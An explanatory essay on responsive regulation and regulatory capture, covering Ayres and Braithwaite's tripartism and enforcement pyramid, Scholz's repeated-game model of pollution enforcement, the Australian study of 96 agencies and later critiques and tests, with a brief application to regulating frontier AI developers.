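# Responsive regulation and tripartism: can a regulator's closeness to industry improve oversight, and does the case hold for frontier AI?

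## Why closeness to industry both helps and endangers a regulator

Responsive regulation is an approach to enforcing business law in which officials begin with persuasion and become tougher or gentler depending on how each firm behaves. In *Responsive Regulation*, the book that gave the approach its name, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators get better results when they cooperate with firms and escalate only against those that cheat. They also accepted that officials who work closely and amicably with an industry may end up serving its interests. Their remedy, tripartism, brings a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental body, into the relationship as a full third party.

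Regulation here means rule-making plus more or less systematic checks on compliance, by public agencies that stand at arm's length from the firms they oversee, as Colin Scott describes it in *The regulatory state and beyond*. Because the rules never settle everything, officials choose which premises to visit, which breaches to overlook, and whether to send a letter or go to court. This freedom to decide how to use legal powers is called discretion, and regulators have a lot of it because offences are so common. In *Of Manners Gentle*, a study of Australian regulators, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) cite a survey in which 32 per cent of the petrol pumps in the Australian Capital Territory gave motorists short measure. They reasoned that even the smallest agency faces more offences than it could ever pursue. Scott notes that lawyers worry about discretion because two firms that commit the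 same breach may get different treatment and outsiders may never learn why.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public purpose of its law. It can happen without bribery, because officials meet the industry far more often than they meet the public and can come to sympathise with it. The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), described this as a life cycle. Public outcry leads to the creation of an agency, which at first regulates its industry zealously. Then public attention moves elsewhere, and the agency settles into protecting the firms it was meant to police.

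The economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation does not have to decline before it serves an industry, because the industry usually acquires it in the first place and it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler took from Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, the idea that a compact group of producers will organise, lobby and fund campaigns where scattered consumers will not (ProMarket 2021). Readers now treat his article as the source of the idea of "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. His thesis was also too sweeping, and a fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

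### Punish or persuade

Two rival views of how a regulator should handle breaches usually go by the names the sociologist Albert Reiss gave them, "deterrence" and "compliance". In a deterrence style, the agency patrols for breaches, builds a case and takes it to court, so that the punishment discourages both the offender and others who see it. In a compliance style, officials negotiate, advise and offer technical help, and go to court rarely and late.

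Ayres and Braithwaite describe the faults of both persuasion and punishment. A firm that cares only about money will exploit an agency that only ever persuades. Punishment is expensive, and they remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. It also makes managers who think of themselves as law-abiding resentful, and it teaches an industry to resist by looking for loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more specific rules.

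Much depends on what motivates firms. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and he concluded that most business people have both a profit-maximising self and a law-abiding one. His best evidence is from nursing homes. Where the authorities never prosecuted, and managers knew it, profit-making homes still quite often agreed to costly improvements, which is hard to explain if firms respond only to deterrence. But this evidence is about what managers agreed to in front of an inspector, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that responsible talk quite often came without responsible action.

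According to Ayres and Braithwaite, most regulators favoured compliance and most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence. The scholars took the regulators' gentleness as a sign of capture, while the regulators thought the scholars were tough because they had never had to get a result out of a real company. Keith Hawkins, a British scholar who summarised thirty-five studies of regulatory agencies, judged the compliance style by far the more common in Britain and North America. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan disagreed about the United States, where they saw inspectors sticking unreasonably to the rules.

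### What a regulator gains and risks

An agency that stays close to its industry gets information it could not get otherwise. Recruits from the industry know how firms cut corners and where to look for the evidence, and for this reason Australian law required every mine-safety inspector to have extensive mining experience. Grabosky and Braithwaite add that these recruits command respect and can use old contacts to get a problem fixed quickly.

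Closeness also allows solutions that the rules don't specify. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which the law requires a factory to install a scrubber, a device that strips sulphur from exhaust gas. The firm could instead develop a production process that removes more sulphur for less money. It will only take that risk if it trusts the agency not to demand the scrubber later, and the agency will only allow it if it trusts the firm's account of what the new process does.

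Litigation, by comparison, achieved very little for Australian agencies. For more than half of those that prosecuted, the average fine was under $200. One car dealer offered a consumer-affairs investigator $1,000 to drop a case. The investigator ignored the offer, and the court fined the dealer $200.

The risks are harder to see, partly because closeness hides them. The Australian Drug Evaluation Committee advised the health minister on which medicines to allow on the market. Its members could hold shares in drug companies without declaring them, and some accepted large research grants and overseas trips from companies whose products they assessed. Officials assured Grabosky and Braithwaite of their faith in the members' calibre. Outsiders had no way to check whether that faith was justified, though Grabosky and Braithwaite do not show that a bad drug got through. The "revolving door", the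 movement of staff between regulator and industry, also gives officials a reason to be pleasant to a possible future employer. This was a modest problem in Australia at the time, with nine agencies complaining that industry poached their best people, mostly lawyers and accountants.

### The study of 96 agencies

*Of Manners Gentle* is still useful because it covers nearly all of Australia's major business regulators. Grabosky and Braithwaite approached 101 agencies and interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, mostly during 1984. The agencies ranged from the Australian Taxation Office, with 15,000 staff, to a pair of weights-and-measures inspectors. The researchers coded 127 variables for each agency and examined which were associated with a high or low number of convictions over the three years to mid-1984. One agency in three had prosecuted nobody over the latest three years. Lack of powers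 does not explain this, since 77 per cent of agencies could inspect private premises without a warrant, which the police could not.

"Relational distance" predicted convictions. The term comes from the sociologist Donald Black, who held that people use formal law more readily against strangers than against those they know. Four measures of closeness were associated with fewer convictions. Most of the obvious explanations failed. Agencies in states with long conservative rule were no gentler, and agencies with greater powers were no tougher. Bernstein's life cycle did not appear either, since agencies founded in the pro-regulation years of the early 1970s did not prosecute more than older ones.

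| Measure of closeness | Median convictions, close agencies | Median convictions, distant agencies | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms regulated | 0 (fewer than 50 firms) | 30.5 (over 1,000 firms) | Holds |
| Range of industries | 2.5 (one industry) | 10.5 (several) | Weaker |
| Same inspectors regularly see the same firms | 0.5 (yes) | 15 (no) | Disappears |
| Inspectors recruited from industry | 1.5 (over half) | 10 (under a quarter) | Disappears |

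Large agencies convict more people simply because they are large, so Grabosky and Braithwaite recalculated convictions per hundred staff. The link between convictions and recruiting from industry disappeared, which they called "somewhat of a blow" to capture theories. They also separated out sixteen agencies that dealt mainly with very large companies. Among the rest, regular contact with industry made almost no difference, with a median of 35.5 convictions per hundred staff for agencies that had it and 37 for those that did not. The sixteen had a median of 0.2.

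All sixteen were also in frequent contact with their firms, so the data cannot show whether closeness or corporate size kept them out of court. The Reserve Bank of Australia never prosecuted the trading banks. Grabosky and Braithwaite suspected this was both because its officers and the bankers belonged to the same club and because the banks were formidable opponents. For example, the Trade Practices Commission, the one agency with a clear policy of giving priority to cases against big business, took on Australia's largest transport companies and lost. It then faced legal costs greater than its annual budget and decided not to appeal.

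When Ayres and Braithwaite cited Grabosky and Braithwaite's study in 1992, they listed all four conditions but left out the controls. The evidence is strongest for the number of firms, considerably weaker for the single industry, and shaky for the other two. The study measured how often agencies went to court, not how well firms behaved, and Grabosky and Braithwaite declined to say whether closeness was good or bad.

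### Two theories and a dilemma

Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that two quite different theories predict the four conditions. One is the theory of cooperation that the political scientist Robert Axelrod developed and Scholz applied to regulation. It holds that two parties who expect to meet again can cooperate now because each can punish the other later for cheating. An agency that oversees few firms in one industry, and whose inspectors keep returning to the same plants and know the people there, has good reason to expect to deal with those firms again.

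The other theory is capture, or its cruder form, corruption. When an inspector and a firm expect to meet again, a corrupt bargain also becomes workable. The inspector can collect on every visit, the firm can keep buying lower standards, and the two can sound each other out slowly at little risk. Ayres and Braithwaite point to police forces, where corruption is concentrated in the squads that deal with prostitution, gambling and drugs, because their officers see the same offenders year after year, while murder detectives rarely do.

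A low conviction count is consistent with both stories. Telling them apart requires knowing whether mines became safer and rivers cleaner under the friendly agencies, which conviction counts don't measure. Braithwaite and colleagues separately examined corruption allegations in the same agencies, using data that Ayres and Braithwaite call highly speculative. Corruption seemed most likely where an agency both cooperated closely with firms and regularly punished them. This makes sense because an official can sell leniency only if the firm has something to fear. The result is awkward for Ayres and Braithwaite, who recommend combining cooperation with punishment.

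*Tripartism* (1991), the article from which the book's argument about capture grew, says that the standard solutions to capture and corruption inhibit the evolution of cooperation. An agency can rotate its staff so that no inspector gets to know a firm too well, but this also stops inspectors and firms from building up a history. Some Australian agencies refused to rotate staff for this reason. A legislature can replace discretion with narrow rules, but then the factory with the better process still has to install the scrubber. It can also give one agency many industries to watch, but that agency will rarely meet each firm and will understand it less.

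In 1992 there was little evidence on how much cooperation a regulator loses by rotating its inspectors. If regular contact made no difference once company size was taken into account, the loss might be smaller than Ayres and Braithwaite feared. They still treated the dilemma as severe, and asked whether officials could keep wide discretion but be held accountable for it in a new way. They proposed tripartism to deal with officials who sell out, and an enforcement pyramid to deal with firms that cheat, with responses that escalate from persuasion to loss of licence.

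Only a handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, so an agency that oversees them will have few firms, in one industry, and will deal with the same people repeatedly. Much of the firms' work is secret for commercial and security reasons, and outsiders mostly see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. Governments also depend on the firms' expertise, because many of the people who know how to test such a model work for a developer or used to, and an agency that wants them has to recruit from the industry. All four of the Australian conditions are therefore likely to hold from the first day, whatever enforcement style the agency prefers, and rotating staff would help little with so few firms to rotate them between. Nine of the agencies in the Australian study regulated fewer than fifty companies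 each, and none of the nine obtained a conviction over three years.

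## Tit-for-tat and the enforcement pyramid

Tit-for-tat means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats, and forgiving it when it returns to cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend it to regulators, using two arguments that start from opposite views of business. One assumes that firms care only about money and comes from John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a repeated game in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). The other comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork among managers, many of whom seemed to care about obeying the law as well. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid is meant to give an agency more than one way to retaliate.

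### Scholz's pollution game

An agency deals with a firm whose factory emits sulphur. In each round, the firm either complies or evades. The agency either cooperates, by monitoring lightly and overlooking technical breaches, or uses deterrence, by insisting on the letter of the law. The agency wants to remove as many tons of sulphur a year as it can, and the firm wants to minimize its total spending on compliance and penalties.

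| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3m |

When the firm and the agency both cooperate, the firm develops a cleaner production process for $2m, and the agency does not insist on the scrubber that the rules require. If the firm evades while the agency trusts it, the firm spends only $1m and removes half as much sulphur as it would by cooperating. If the agency lets the firm pay for the new process and then demands the scrubber anyway, this costs the firm $4m and removes 125 tons. When neither trusts the other, the firm does only what the letter of the law requires, which costs $3m and removes 75 tons.

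Suppose the firm and the agency meet only once. If the agency cooperates, evading costs the firm $1m instead of $2m. If the agency deters, evading costs it $3m instead of $4m. The firm therefore saves $1m by evading, whatever it expects the agency to do. The agency also does better by deterring, which gets it 25 more tons whether the firm complies or evades. So both defect and end up with 75 tons at $3m, when both would have preferred 100 tons at $2m. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

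If the firm and the agency expect to meet again, their incentives change by an amount that depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. Scholz calculated δ by multiplying the ordinary discount on future money by the player's estimate of the chance of another round. A firm that values next year's dollar at 95 cents and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agency will be back next year has a δ of 0.57.

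Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat and a firm cheats once, then complies. The firm saves $1m in the round when it cheats. In the next round the agency retaliates while the firm complies, so the firm pays $4m instead of $2m. After that, both cooperate again. The firm values a loss one round away at δ times its face value, so it gains nothing by cheating if 2δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 0.5.

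The firm could also cheat permanently. It would then save $1m once and pay $3m instead of $2m in every later round. In present value, the extra $1m a round comes to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ) million dollars, which is at least the $1m saved when δ is at least 0.5. Both calculations give the same threshold because the payoffs are evenly spaced. The agency also has this threshold, since demanding the scrubber gains it 25 tons now and loses it 50 tons in the next round.

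At δ = 0.9, the present value of the firm's costs is $20m if it always complies, about $24m if it alternates between complying and cheating, and $28m if it always cheats. At δ = 0.3 the order reverses, and always complying costs the most.

The threshold also depends on how much the agency's toughest response costs the firm. If that response left a cheating firm paying $2.2m a round instead of $3m, the firm would keep cheating unless its δ was above 0.83. This is why so much of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument is about giving regulators credible penalties.

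Scholz thought tit-for-tat suited an agency because it never provokes a firm that was going to cooperate, and because it loses heavily to a persistent evader only once, before the agency retaliates in the next round. Scholz also thought it suitable because it lets a firm that reforms return to cooperation almost at once and is simple enough for firms to recognise.

However, the game does not prove that cooperation will happen. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge in a note that once cooperation is possible in a repeated game, infinitely many worse outcomes are possible too, and they assume that the players will settle on the most profitable one. An agency and an industry that already distrust each other could go on doing so indefinitely, because neither would gain by changing alone. Ayres and Braithwaite also doubt that many real agencies are tempted to demand the scrubber after the firm has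 built something better. If they aren't, cooperation is easier than it would be with Scholz's numbers, because only the firm needs a reason to keep its word.

### When the agency may not notice

In this game the agency always finds out that the firm has cheated. As an illustration of what happens when it might not, suppose the costs are the same but the agency notices evasion with probability q in each round, and never cooperates with the firm again once it has. Cheating saves the firm $1m now. With probability q the firm then pays an extra $1m in every later round, which is worth δ/(1−δ) million dollars today. The firm complies if q × δ/(1−δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if q is at least (1−δ)/δ.

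Permanent deterrence is harsher than tit-for-tat, though. If the agency goes back to cooperating after one round, a firm caught cheating loses only $2m in the next round, so the agency must notice evasion with a probability of at least 1/(2δ).

| Discount factor δ | Lowest q if the agency deters for good | Lowest q if it forgives after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
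| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A firm that cares a lot about the future will comply even if the agency catches only one evasion in nine, as long as the agency never forgives. But a forgiving agency has to catch more than half of evasions. Forgiveness therefore weakens deterrence when an agency detects few evasions, and Ayres and Braithwaite do not discuss this drawback.

Some agencies can observe little of what they regulate. The legal scholars Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, describe how inspectors policed fishing quotas in England. Boats moved around and could land fish in many places, and the budget paid for inspecting only a very small share of vessels and landings. The quota system relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. Britain's National Audit Office concluded in 2003 that it was impossible to determine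 how many infringements went undetected, and an agency in this position cannot estimate q.

Ayres and Braithwaite's partial answer is that q depends on how inspectors behave. Braithwaite watched safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it, because they wanted the inspector to insist. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspections rarely passed without a useful tip-off from staff. Inspectors who arrived looking like police officers learned much less. But Ayres and Braithwaite add that staff inform partly because they fear punishment themselves and expect to escape it by helping, so an agency that never punishes anyone would also hear less. These are one researcher's observations, without counts. Such tip-offs also depend on the site having staff who disagree with their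 employer and are willing to tell an inspector so.

### The argument from motives

Scholz treats the firm as a single actor that minimises costs, whereas Braithwaite saw managers as having a law-abiding self as well. His evidence came from nursing homes and from interviews that he and the lawyer Brent Fisse conducted with executives at large companies that had been through public scandals. Few of the executives thought the scandal had hurt profits, but they cared deeply about it because they valued their own and the company's reputation for its own sake. A pharmaceutical executive also said that her staff kept up standards out of concern for patients. Braithwaite took her seriously because the company could be seen to maintain fairly high standards in a poor country with effectively no drug regulation.

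An inspector needs to know what motivates a manager now. A manager who complies because she thinks it is right may take offence at a threat, however she came to think so. An economist could still call her motive self-interest, because a good reputation is profitable in the long run or because people enjoy feeling honest. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that if every motive counts as self-interest, no observation could ever disprove the claim that people act from self-interest.

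The nursing homes differed in how they ranked care and money. Some set a minimum standard of care and then made as much profit as they could. That minimum could be high, as in the homes that refused to tie residents down, or very low. In Nevada in 1986, 77 per cent of nursing home residents were under physical restraint. Many church and charitable homes gave the best care they could until the money ran out. Others traded care against money and disregarded responsibility when the sums were large enough.

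Ayres and Braithwaite argue that tit-for-tat is the best approach to all of these homes. Persuasion works on managers who already care and can raise the minimum standard of those who care a little. A home that cares but has run out of money will sometimes fall below the legal standard, and then the agency has to punish it to defend the standard. A home that cares only about profit behaves like the firm in Scholz's game. Braithwaite's data can't establish how common each type is, but Ayres and Braithwaite say this does not matter because the advice is the same for all of them.

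Persuasion alone invites exploitation in regulation, as it does in the game, and punishment alone destroys goodwill. One nursing home administrator complained to Braithwaite that inspectors from another agency "always assume the worst", unlike the team she had just dealt with. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe an imaginary taxpayer, Smith, who has honestly misread a rule and claimed too much. Smith fights if the auditor treats him as a cheat, but apologises and pays if the auditor treats him as a responsible citizen who made a mistake.

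They support this with psychological experiments, including more than fifty studies of how rewards, deadlines and surveillance affect motivation. People who think they are acting because of a reward or a threat are less likely to continue once it is gone. Most of these experiments seem to have been with children and students, so they are weak evidence about companies. For business itself, Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from Chester Bowles, who helped run price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey as long as they believed the 5 per cent would get caught. This was an administrator's impression, but it explains why punishment could matter even to firms that are never punished.

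Both arguments therefore lead to the same advice, but for different reasons. In Scholz's game, the agency cooperates first because mutual cooperation has the best payoff, retaliates to penalize cheating, and forgives so that firms gain by returning to compliance. For Braithwaite, cooperating first preserves goodwill. Retaliation gives managers a reason to listen to their law-abiding selves and shows honest firms that cheats don't benefit, while forgiveness builds a commitment to future compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite take this agreement as a sign that the idea is robust.

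The two accounts lead to the same general policy but differ on how visible the penalties should be. A firm that calculates has to know the penalty for cheating, but a manager who wants to be trusted will resent hearing about it. Ayres and Braithwaite answer this problem with a story about a boss who hands an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee knows that the boss could punish a theft and still feels trusted, but would not if the boss said "spend every penny on flowers or you're fired". They conclude that an agency should have great power and rarely mention it. This is plausible for two people who know each other, but whether a company responds to an agency's silence in the same way is an empirical question, and Ayres and Braithwaite call for research on it.

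### Building the pyramid

In Scholz's model, the agency can only cooperate or deter. Braithwaite had already proposed a wider range of responses in *To Punish or Persuade*, his 1985 book on coal mine safety, and the pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* has six levels.

The inspector starts at the base of the pyramid with persuasion, explaining the problem and agreeing with the manager on how to fix it. If the problem isn't fixed, the agency sends a warning letter. The next step is a civil penalty, which fines the firm without accusing anyone of a crime. If the firm still refuses to comply, the agency brings a criminal prosecution, which can cost the firm more and puts its name in the newspapers. Above that, the agency shuts the plant or suspends the licence for a time. At the tip, it revokes the licence permanently, which puts the firm out of business.

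Ayres and Braithwaite draw the pyramid wide at the bottom because most enforcement should happen there. An agency climbs only as far as it must to get compliance and comes back down when the firm reforms. The lowest level relies on the firm's sense of responsibility, while fines and prosecutions rely on its self-interest. Suspending or revoking a licence works even on a firm that responds to neither, because a firm without a licence can't go on doing harm. Ayres and Braithwaite say these levels might suit factory safety, pollution or nursing homes, but that banking would need different ones.

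A pyramid with many levels lets the agency match the penalty to the offence. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an industry with five offences of increasing seriousness, A to E, and a law with only two penalties, which the public thinks right for C and D. The agency can't use either penalty for A or B without an outcry, so those offences go unpunished. E gets a penalty that everyone thinks too mild, and a bold firm may find E worth committing. Criminal law has the same problem. Juries who think death an excessive sentence for rape will acquit, and many police officers will not arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison.

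The pyramid also discourages firms from delaying. Langbein and Kerwin, whose 1985 model Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, pointed out that firms negotiate with agencies about compliance. A firm that holds out may win a concession and will at least postpone its costs, so holding out can be rational even when complying would be worthwhile. This tactic stops working if each refusal moves the firm up a level and brings more frequent inspections.

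An agency can keep the upper levels of the pyramid affordable by getting firms to help punish themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who published reports on the companies' misconduct and the need to dismiss or demote senior managers. A firm that accepts this gets back to normal sooner than one that fights, and the agency spends much less.

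Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. The state starts by letting an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The next step is detailed state rules, first with punishment at the agency's discretion and then with automatic punishment. The threat of stricter regulation gives an industry association a reason to discipline members that cheat, since all members would suffer from it.

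### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite also make the seemingly paradoxical claim that an agency with more drastic powers will use force less often. When the sanctions at the top of the pyramid are more severe, more cases are resolved at the base, because firms that know how far the agency could go will settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite call such an agency a "benign big gun".

The label comes from the study of 96 Australian agencies, in which a cluster of regulators had enormous powers but hardly ever used them and rarely prosecuted anyone. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank or seize its gold. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a station's licence, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at extraordinary cost. Commentators described the Broadcasting Tribunal's approach as regulation by raised eyebrows.

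This evidence is thin because, as Ayres and Braithwaite admit, the study could not measure results. The Reserve Bank may have frightened the banks into compliance, or its officers may not have wanted to upset fellow members of the bankers' club.

The effect also depends on what firms believe. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors had little real threat behind them, because the courts imposed trivial fines. The inspectors stressed how horrible a court appearance would be and made each step seem to lead inevitably to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite think this bluff would soon fail in a country as litigious as the United States, where a firm could call it. An agency can also weaken itself by what it says in public. In 1987 the chairman of the Broadcasting Tribunal told the press that gaps in the law had made it a "toothless tiger", although it still had its powers over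 other matters. A famous victory over a powerful company might give an agency authority for years, though it might lose that authority after a single defeat.

An enforcement pyramid can fail in two places. One is the tip, where the sanction may be too severe to use. An agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air can't do that for a modest breach, and the station knows it, so the threat is empty. The result resembles the pollution game with a weak penalty, in which only very patient firms comply. Baldwin and Black give the examples of revoking a major utility's licence, which the regulator could never do because people need the service, and deregistering a political party.

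A pyramid may also lack a middle, leaving the agency with only advice and letters at one end and catastrophic penalties at the other, and no practical way to respond to a firm that ignores the letters. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to a country that has nuclear weapons and no army. They consider a pyramid with a middle but no tip no better. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces, constantly issued small fines with nothing serious behind them, and they thought this lost the goodwill of firms without frightening any of them.

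This approach gives officials a lot of power to decide which firms get a warning letter and which are prosecuted. Besides tripartism, Ayres and Braithwaite want firms to be able to appeal to independent courts, and the law to cap penalties and specify which offences can attract them.

### Cases where it fails

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that tit-for-tat does not work in one-off encounters, such as a foreign visitor's breach of customs rules or many types of fraud. There is no next round, so the discount factor is zero and a firm that cares only about money will cheat every time an agency tries persuasion. Because the agency cannot afford to punish every offence, they argue that it should save punishment for the most serious ones. It should ask the other offenders to put things right voluntarily and accept that only the responsible ones will.

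The other case is the firm that responds neither to reason nor to money. Braithwaite never met one, but regulators told him about nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the government close them down. Fines don't work on such owners, so the agency has to remove the licence or the residents. Ayres and Braithwaite would still begin with persuasion, on the grounds that such owners are rare and nobody can identify them in advance. Treating a normal firm as hopeless could do a lot of damage.

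Very strict standards have a related problem. If complying would threaten a firm's survival, the firm may decide it has nothing to lose and evade the standard altogether. A tougher standard can then lead to more pollution than a moderate one.

### Objections to the design

Baldwin and Black accept that the pyramid was a big improvement on the old argument over whether to punish or persuade. Most of their objections concern situations where escalating step by step is a mistake.

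The most serious of these is catastrophic risk. If a single breach could cause a disaster, the agency can't wait for persuasion to fail and then try a warning letter. It may need to begin near the top of the pyramid. In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption that an agency should hold to until the gentler strategies fail. A presumption allows exceptions, but here the failure of the gentler strategy may be the disaster itself. An agency would have to decide beforehand which breaches to treat as exceptions, and the pyramid provides no guidance on this.

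Baldwin and Black also think that starting at the bottom of the pyramid with every firm can be wasteful. Much of what firms do depends on competition or on their industry's culture, and an agency that already knows firms of a certain type ignore advice should not spend time advising them. Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that the mix of firms doesn't matter looks doubtful on Scholz's own numbers. If some firms play tit-for-tat and the rest always evade, then at δ = 0.9 an agency that plays tit-for-tat gains 200 tons, in present value, from each firm that reciprocates and loses 25 tons to each that doesn't, compared with an agency that always deters. It does better overall unless nearly nine firms in ten always evade. At δ = 0.6, the gain is only 12.5 tons, and the agency does worse overall if more than a third of firms always evade. Starting with cooperation is therefore safe in long relationships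 but risky in short ones.

Braithwaite has partly accepted the point about types of firm. By 2002 he was recommending that an agency still start with negotiation but then choose its response according to what it learns. Virtuous firms would get further negotiation and a chance to repair the harm, rational firms would get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones would lose their licences. Baldwin and Black regard this as a fundamental break with the game theory. The approach also requires inspectors to make the kind of judgement that Ayres and Braithwaite warned against in 1992, when they described regulators who treated a company as a cheat one month and as a good citizen the next, sometimes because they were dealing with a different manager.

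Several other objections are practical:

- An agency may find it hard to come back down after a prosecution, since the firm now distrusts it. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised this problem themselves.
- Firms do not rank penalties in the same order. Bad publicity may frighten a well-known company more than a fine and mean nothing to a small operator, so that what looks like escalation to the agency may not feel like it to the firm.
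- A firm may answer to several regulators. Three kinds of body enforced the rules on cattle identification in England, and a farmer who gets different messages from each of them can't tell what cooperation will bring.
- The agency may lack the money, the legal powers or the political support to climb. A British review of penalties in 2006 found many regulators with no serious sanction to fall back on.
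- Senior officials may decide to be tough on a type of offence for reasons of their own, such as pressure from the press, and a firm's good behaviour then makes no difference.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung, as summarised by Baldwin and Black, objects in principle that the pyramid ties the severity of the response to the firm's attitude. A firm that does widespread harm and then cooperates gets gentle treatment, while a firm that commits a minor breach and argues about it can end up in court. Yeung considers this disproportionate and unfair between firms. The legal caps that Ayres and Braithwaite propose would prevent the most disproportionate penalties, such as revoking a licence for a trivial offence, but would not stop an agency from going easy on a serious one. Guidelines could make an agency's decisions more consistent, but Baldwin and Black warn that they might bury responsive regulation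 in costly procedure.

Baldwin and Black propose what they call really responsive regulation, in which an agency considers not only whether a firm complies but also how firms think, the institutions around the agency, whether its tools work against each other, its own results, and changes in any of these. They divide enforcement into detecting bad behaviour, developing tools, applying them, assessing the results and modifying the approach. The pyramid is mainly about applying tools. In the fisheries case, the quota rules obliged fishermen to throw dead fish back into the sea, which the fishermen thought unnatural. Baldwin and Black expected them to land the fish without declaring them, which would spoil the data the agency needed both to catch offenders and to know whether its approach was working. The agency would have to change the rule or the way it collected information, which no sequence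 of penalties would do.

The criticism about detection is the strongest, because an agency can't play tit-for-tat if it doesn't know when a firm has cheated. The rest of Baldwin and Black's proposal is hard to test. They admit that it offers a way of framing the problem more than a set of answers, and that it may require more analysis than agencies can manage. By contrast, an inspector using the pyramid at least knows what to do next.

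This simplicity may partly explain the pyramid's success. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out in many respects, and asks why the idea remained so attractive. He suggests that practitioners liked it because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they already wanted, while scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without political arguments about how to regulate capitalist economies. The drawback, according to Mascini, was that the literature reduced responsive regulation to its pyramid and neglected the questions of value that had been central to the book.

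Braithwaite's later restatements also move the emphasis away from the pyramid. He now describes flexible listening to the people involved as more fundamental than the ladder of penalties. He has added a pyramid of supports, in which an agency rewards and spreads good practice so that leading firms raise the standard and then pull laggards up towards it. For poor countries, where the state may be too weak to escalate against a powerful corporation, he proposes that it enlist other organisations, such as campaign groups or other businesses, to apply the pressure it can't. Colin Scott, who had criticised the theory for centring too much on the state, has since withdrawn much of that criticism as a misreading, though he notes that the book has been most influential for what it says about the state.

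The same summary by Braithwaite opens with tripartism before turning to the pyramid. He writes that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. Agencies that adopted only the pyramid gave officials more discretion without the tripartism that was supposed to keep them honest.

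## What tests of escalating enforcement have found

Agencies in several countries adopted the enforcement pyramid before researchers had tested it much. Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that the ideas behind responsive regulation drew on substantial evidence, but researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole.

Responsive regulation is harder to test because Ayres and Braithwaite described responsiveness as an attitude and declined to give a fixed set of prescriptions. They said the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history, so a defender can explain away almost any bad result. But their claim that agencies with tougher sanctions get better compliance and use force less can be tested.

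To test escalating enforcement, a researcher has to find out whether the agency escalates against firms that resist and relaxes when they reform, whether firms notice, and whether they comply more as a result. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. For example, frequent cooperation between inspectors and firms could mean that the enforcement pyramid is working or that inspectors dislike conflict.

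### Workplace safety in 34 American states

Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, tested the main implication of his pollution game by comparing how much enforcement by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reduced workplace injuries across 34 states. He counted enforcement as cooperative when an agency concentrated its toughness on the "bad apples", and found that enforcement reduced injuries more in states where the agency did this.

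Scholz's comparison of states is some of the best evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, because it measures injuries rather than how often agencies went to court. It supports cooperation backed by sanctions, not persuasion alone, since the cooperative agencies did punish the worst firms. However, a comparison between states can't show what happened between one inspector and one factory, so it can't show whether agencies forgave firms that reformed. States also differ in many other ways. For example, an agency may find it easier to cooperate where employers were already improving.

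Injury rates aren't quite a measure of compliance either. The designers of an American cooperative safety programme estimated that enforcing the rules could prevent only 40 to 60 per cent of the injuries that keep workers off work. If they were right, a cooperative agency could reduce injuries by getting firms to fix hazards that the rules don't cover, and a count of violations would miss that improvement.

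Scholz also found that enforcement was less effective in states with more labour involvement. He concluded that the people a policy is meant to benefit may oppose and even sabotage the strategy that would help them most. He reasoned that outsiders find it hard to monitor an inspector who uses discretion well, so workers and their unions may prefer rigid enforcement, which they can check, to flexible enforcement.

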